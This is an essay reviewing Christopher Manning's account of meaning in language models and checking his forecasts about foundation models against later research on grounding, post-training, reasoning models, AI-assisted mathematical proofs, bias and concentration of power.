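If reference does matter, a model may get it from the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue for this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved that, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, which means his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke has no experience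 of Peano and knows almost nothing true about him, but unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

On this view, which philosophers call externalism, the fact that a model has seen only text doesn't show that its words can't refer. The text's history links it to the world, whether or not the model has access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, and perhaps on whether it can intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises an objection about intention. Luke can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so reference may require intention even though it requires little knowledge.

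Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument supports Manning less than it may seem to. Luke's network of connections for "Peano" is tiny and mostly wrong, but his word still refers to Peano. Reference must therefore be different from richness of meaning, and a model's words could refer even if the model understood very little.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe a 2022 survey that asked NLP researchers whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so respondents could agree without believing that GPT-3 understood language.

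Mitchell and Krakauer count Manning among those who think language models understand, but the line they quote from him is about a "sense of optimism" that systems with some general intelligence are emerging. His argument about meaning would have been better evidence. They argue that human understanding relies on concepts that include knowledge of causes, and that high test scores can't establish that a model has this kind of understanding. BERT, for instance, came close to human performance on a test of arguments, but its score fell to about chance when researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer helped predict the right answers. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that large models may have a new, non-human kind of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists conceptual role and inherited reference among the main replies to sceptics, along with Ellie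 Pavlick's proposal to settle the question by studying the models' internal representations.

### Two misreadings of Manning

Weil writes that Manning "proposed the term distributional semantics" and believes that language "doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself". The first statement is wrong, because Manning presents distributional semantics as the existing approach of modern NLP and cites a 2016 introduction to it, and Bender and Koller's 2020 paper has a section with that title. The second overstates his view. Manning thinks a word can have some meaning for someone who knows it only through other words, but the network of connections he describes also includes objects in the world, and a person who has held a shehnai has connections that they cannot get from text. Consistent with this, he told Weil that the view that meaning requires reference is "narrow" but not completely invalid,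 and asked for "a broader sense of meaning". He also admitted that meaning is difficult to define.

In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) cites the essay among works that would drop the distinction between human and machine understanding and "imply models will close the gap soon enough". Moore associates this group with the view that only reliable behaviour counts and that larger models will achieve it. The essay doesn't support this, since Manning expects the models "to remain limited", without a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning. His work with probes also shows that he cares what happens inside them. Manning's account of meaning as a network is closer to Moore's preferred test, whether a system forms internal representations similar enough to a person's, than to the view Moore assigns to him.

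### What the models' meanings lack

If Manning is right that text gives real but incomplete meanings, models should do worst where meaning depends most on the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales, following the same instructions as the thousands of people who had already rated them. The scales included how exciting or calming a word is, and how much a person experiences what it names, such as a flower, by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

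Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with a person as closely as two people agree with each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement, such as pleasantness or size | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

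Manning's account predicts this pattern. Training on images seems to help too, since GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, never matched people on a sensory or movement scale.

It is also unclear how far such ratings measure a lack of experience. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini further training on human ratings. They measured how closely the model's pattern of similarities between English words matched the human pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from 0.192 to 0.724, although the model had gained no sensory experience. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.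 Training on similar information in a question-and-answer format helped far less. Perhaps the model already had much of the knowledge and learned how to apply it to ratings.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar split in 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into types such as bodily experience, emotion and word association. Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The highest correlation between a model's answers and people's was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The people responded to German words and the models to English ones, but a second experiment with different words and categories found nearly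 the same gap.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, touch and so on, the best model reached 0.76, against a human figure of 0.89, and larger models did score higher. So the models have many of the connections that people have, but don't use them in the same way when they aren't asked about them. Manning's picture of dense and sparse networks leaves out this difference, because it covers only how many connections there are, not when a speaker uses them.

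In his talk slides, *Large Language Models in 2025*, Manning (2025) wrote that scaled-up models no longer appear to be doing statistical prediction but to be "a machine that understands language!". Seven slides later, he put the heading "Models don't understand well what they read!" above an example of legal research systems that retrieve documents and still give false answers. Both remarks can be true if understanding comes in degrees. But the legal failures are of a different kind from not knowing how a shehnai sounds. A model may have rich connections for "appeal" and "liable" and still misreport what one judge decided in one case. Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as recovering what a particular writer meant by particular words is more useful for describing that failure.

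## How have the essay's forecasts held up?

Manning ends the essay by looking beyond language models to a broader class, foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues had just introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Manning was one of the paper's more than one hundred Stanford authors. They define a foundation model as one, such as BERT or GPT-3, that learns from broad data, usually by self-supervision, and that people can adapt to many tasks. "Language model" seemed too narrow because the same methods were spreading to images, speech and protein sequences. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished until someone builds on it.

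Bommasani and colleagues also worried about what they called homogenization. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. An improvement to one of those models helps everything built on it, but any flaw spreads in the same way. Manning starts from the same observation and makes five forecasts:

1. A fairly small number of foundation models will handle most information processing, and perhaps control robots. They will be expensive to train but easy to adapt, possibly just by plain instructions.
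2. The most promising direction is to build models that also take in images and other sensory data.
3. The models will probably remain limited, without a human-level ability for "careful logical or causal reasoning".
4. Reliance on a few models will bring risks of concentrated power, widespread bias and uncertainty about safety.
5. In the coming decade, people will get their "first glimpses" of a more general form of AI.

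Only the last forecast has a date and none has a probability, so the verdicts depend partly on how strictly one reads words like "most" and "careful".

### A few models that follow instructions

Manning was largely right about how people would use these models, but in 2021 plain instructions often failed. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and in ordinary text a question may lead to another question as naturally as to an answer.

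He returned to this problem in his 2025 talk, which Stanford Linguistics' *Look Who's Talking* dates to a workshop on 13–14 February. There Manning divided the history of large language models into three eras: scaling them up, getting them to do what people want, and "thinking". He had written the essay in the scaling era. What followed was post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text. A common version has three steps:

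1. People write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

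If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's prediction is

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Instructions did become enough for many tasks, but only after developers had collected a great deal of human feedback. Training on this feedback uses a model that scores responses. If it gives response A a 2 and response B a 1, it predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Manning does not discuss this training in the essay, but he credits it with making ChatGPT a household name, which GPT-3 had not become.

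In the talk, he gave the example of someone asking for a burger with blue cheese and fries. The model turns the request into a structured order that a delivery company's software can read. Programs of the 1970s made similar translations with hand-written grammars, but each handled only the subject its programmers had chosen.

Instructions alone were still not enough for some tasks in 2024. In *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models*, Manning (2024) reported results from WebArena, a test in which models operate realistic copies of websites. A small Llama model completed 1% of the tasks from instructions alone, and 7.2% after fine-tuning on 650 demonstrations. GPT-4o, a much larger model, completed 14.4%. One difficulty is that a model can't know where to find a shop's subscriptions page until it has explored the site. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

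The models are also as expensive as Manning expected. By his estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1 took about two months on 16,000 Nvidia chips and cost around $25 million. There are also few leading models. In April 2026 he described people trying GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and keeping the one they liked. The word "most" is the weak point in the forecast, since ordinary software still does routine data processing such as running payrolls.

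### Images, video and robots

Manning illustrated the promise of sensory data with DALL·E, a 2021 model that drew pictures from written descriptions. Models that handle images soon became normal, but vision has contributed less than he hoped. He told Latent Space in April 2026 that in models combining vision and language, language does "90% of the work" and the vision barely works. He cited no measurement, so the number is best read as a figure of speech.

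His doubts go back to the 2010s, when he worked on systems that answered questions about pictures. If someone asked how many people were sitting at a table, a system would answer two whatever the picture showed, because it relied on which answers were likely in general.

Manning blames the reliance on pixels, which carry none of the abstraction of a word such as "professor" or "condescending". This weakness can be hard to see in video generators, because their pictures look convincing even when the model cannot predict how the objects would behave. He judges a world model, a model of how an environment works, by whether it can predict the effects of a particular action, ideally minutes ahead. Online video is poor training data for this because it shows what happened without recording which actions were taken.

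Moonlake, the company Manning helps lead, takes a different approach. Its reasoning model writes code that builds a world in a game engine. For a bowling game, the model works out the geometry, physics, sounds and scoring, and the engine tracks which pins have fallen. A second model then makes the scene look realistic.

Manning has a commercial stake in this debate both because he helps lead Moonlake and because he is a partner at the investment firm AIX Ventures, according to the firm's *Newsroom*. AIX Ventures contributed to Moonlake's $28 million in seed funding, according to Enterprise AI World's *Moonlake AI Emerges from Stealth with $28M Seed*.

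Manning's competitors agree that text is not enough. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the startup World Labs, wrote that language models learn the structure of text, while world models learn the structure of space and time (Fortune, 2026). LeCun goes further and argues that a model producing one token (a word or part of one) at a time can never form a single consistent picture of the world. Manning replied that although the tokens come out in sequence, the transformer's weights work together and could amount to such a picture.

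Manning wrote only "perhaps" about robots, and that caution still seems right. Palazzolo and Hornstein report in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* that Nvidia has been developing a model for humanoid robots and that startups building world models have raised billions of dollars. But they write only that "some researchers believe" world models will be key to working robots, so the approach is still unproven. Language has proved useful even in robotics. Manning noted that the company Physical Intelligence stores a written record of events to help with longer tasks.

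Developers have built what the essay's sensory forecast predicted, but the biggest gains have so far come from elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), language models have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". The most dramatic progress has been in mathematics, which needs hardly any sensory data.

### Logical reasoning

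When the essay came out, Manning's doubts about logical reasoning looked well founded. His later slides include a problem he gave to a version of GPT-3 from March 2022. A book costs $1,000 to produce plus $8 per copy, and sells for $20. How many copies must be sold to make a profit? The model answered 1,250. When the prompt also asked it to work step by step, the same model correctly answered that the number must be greater than 83.33. Each copy brings in $12 more than it costs, and 1,000 divided by 12 is about 83.33.

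In 2024 Manning presented this under a heading about "amazing reasoning examples". The model's conclusion is right, but its steps don't support it. It gives the total cost as 1,008 + 8n, turns 1,008 into −1,008 while rearranging, and then replaces it with 1,000 without explanation. Manning had described this same lack of care in the essay.

Reasoning models improved on this through more reinforcement learning. Typically, a model writes many long attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way often check their own work and abandon approaches that aren't working.

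The 2025 slides show DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, looking for two three-digit palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) that add up to a four-digit palindrome. It tries 999 + 999 and 888 + 888, and rejects both because the sums are not palindromes. Hundreds of lines later, it finds 202 + 909 = 1,111 and 232 + 989 = 1,221, and states that no other totals are possible.

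This is also correct. If the outer digits of the two numbers are a and c and the middle digits are b and d, the sum is 101(a + c) + 10(b + d). Two three-digit numbers can't reach 2,000, so the sum must begin with 1 and therefore end with 1. So a + c = 11, and the sum is a palindrome only if b + d is 0 or 11.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in January 2026 that current models were still at about "the level of a contest problem". The Algorithmic Bridge described this view as obsolete by May.

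On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls the disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open math problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown regretting that the ten did not yet include any of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

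OpenAI then released 372 results on 6 October, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is hard to find an approximate solution even slightly better than a standard method already gives. Rumours of the proof had led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). OpenAI supplied a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

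A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is a Millennium Prize problem, followed on 20 November. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and published 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on the code and confirmed every step within a day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

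Finding good steps in a proof takes more than guessing, even when Lean rejects the bad ones. The Olympiad models also had to satisfy human graders with proofs in ordinary language. A more serious qualification is that Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, he steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Although the achievement was joint, contributing a crucial idea to that proof meets Manning's standard of human-level reasoning.

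The proofs can be very hard to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. That is a fair complaint about the explanation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the logic that Lean has checked.

Manning's forecast about logic has failed. His wording makes it hard to defend the forecast as a claim about pretraining alone, which would exclude models later trained with reinforcement learning. He was discussing the "eventual possibilities" of foundation models, and his definition of them includes adapting a model after pretraining.

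It was a reasonable mistake, because specialists were still unsure years later. In December 2024 Manning helped organise a workshop on whether deliberate reasoning needed a new mechanism or could emerge from a different training method. Different training has been enough for mathematics. Two months later, Manning still listed deliberate, novel reasoning among the breakthroughs that AI needed, along with better planning, better world models, better memory for particular events, learning from less data and lower power use. He noted that a human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip needs 700. The proofs show that AI can do novel reasoning, but they provide little evidence about the other breakthroughs.

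### Causal reasoning

Mathematical proofs are also weak evidence about causal reasoning, which involves working out what would happen if something changed. A proof shows what follows from fixed assumptions, but predicting how many pins a bowling ball will knock down requires knowledge of how objects respond to being hit.

Models still make mistakes about the physical world. Moonlake's founders point out that leading models produce scenes in which solid objects float or pass through each other. Fan-yun Sun, who leads the company with Manning, told Latent Space that video generators are less useful for causal reasoning than people think. Both men have a product to sell, but anyone can easily see such errors.

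However, a video generator's mistakes are weak evidence of how well a language model reasons about causes in words. Manning's forecast about causes is therefore still unresolved, though it seems most likely to hold for physical events.

### The risks of relying on a few models

The danger that a few groups would gain too much power has become more concrete. OpenAI's model for the Erdős problem was not available to the public, so outside mathematicians could study its result but not use the model. However, Manning argued in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 had shown that American companies were at most six months ahead. His Stanford HAI profile also lists a policy brief he co-wrote on China's many open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such competition limits any one company's power, but a six-month lead matters a lot when progress is as fast as it was between the Erdős result and the proof of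 the Riemann hypothesis, which were exactly six months apart.

Manning has become more definite about bias. In the essay he wrote that many users "might suffer" from it. By 2025 he was telling his audience that all generative models are badly biased, and that standard training methods magnify the biases in their data. For example, if 70% of the engineers in a collection of text are men, a model that always chose the most likely pronoun for an engineer would write "he" every time. Manning gives no figures in his slides for how large the effect is in practice.

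Manning also expected that the size of models and their training data would make it hard for people to tell whether a model is safe for a particular use. He described another difficulty to Latent Space in 2026. Good tests seemed easy to design when a model only had to answer questions about a document, but it is much harder to write one that shows whether a model gives good advice about which backpack to buy for a trip. People commonly try several models and keep a favourite, which reveals little about safety. Manning had also warned in 2025 that accidents and misuse become more likely as models act more autonomously and connect to more systems. Both points support his forecast, though they are his own judgments and not measurements.

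Manning does not discuss human extinction in the essay. In his 2025 talk he named climate change and pandemics as the real risks to humanity, and said AI would probably be a key part of the solution.

### First glimpses of general AI

Manning's forecast that people would get their first glimpses of more general AI in "the coming decade" was correct but far too cautious. ChatGPT provided those glimpses in November 2022, about six months after the essay. Progress has since gone well beyond glimpses, and within five years of the essay, a general-purpose model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

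Even in 2026, it was easy to underestimate how fast AI was improving. Litt's view of AI's mathematical ability was out of date within four months. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things any more, and the next morning he learned of Alpöge's proof.
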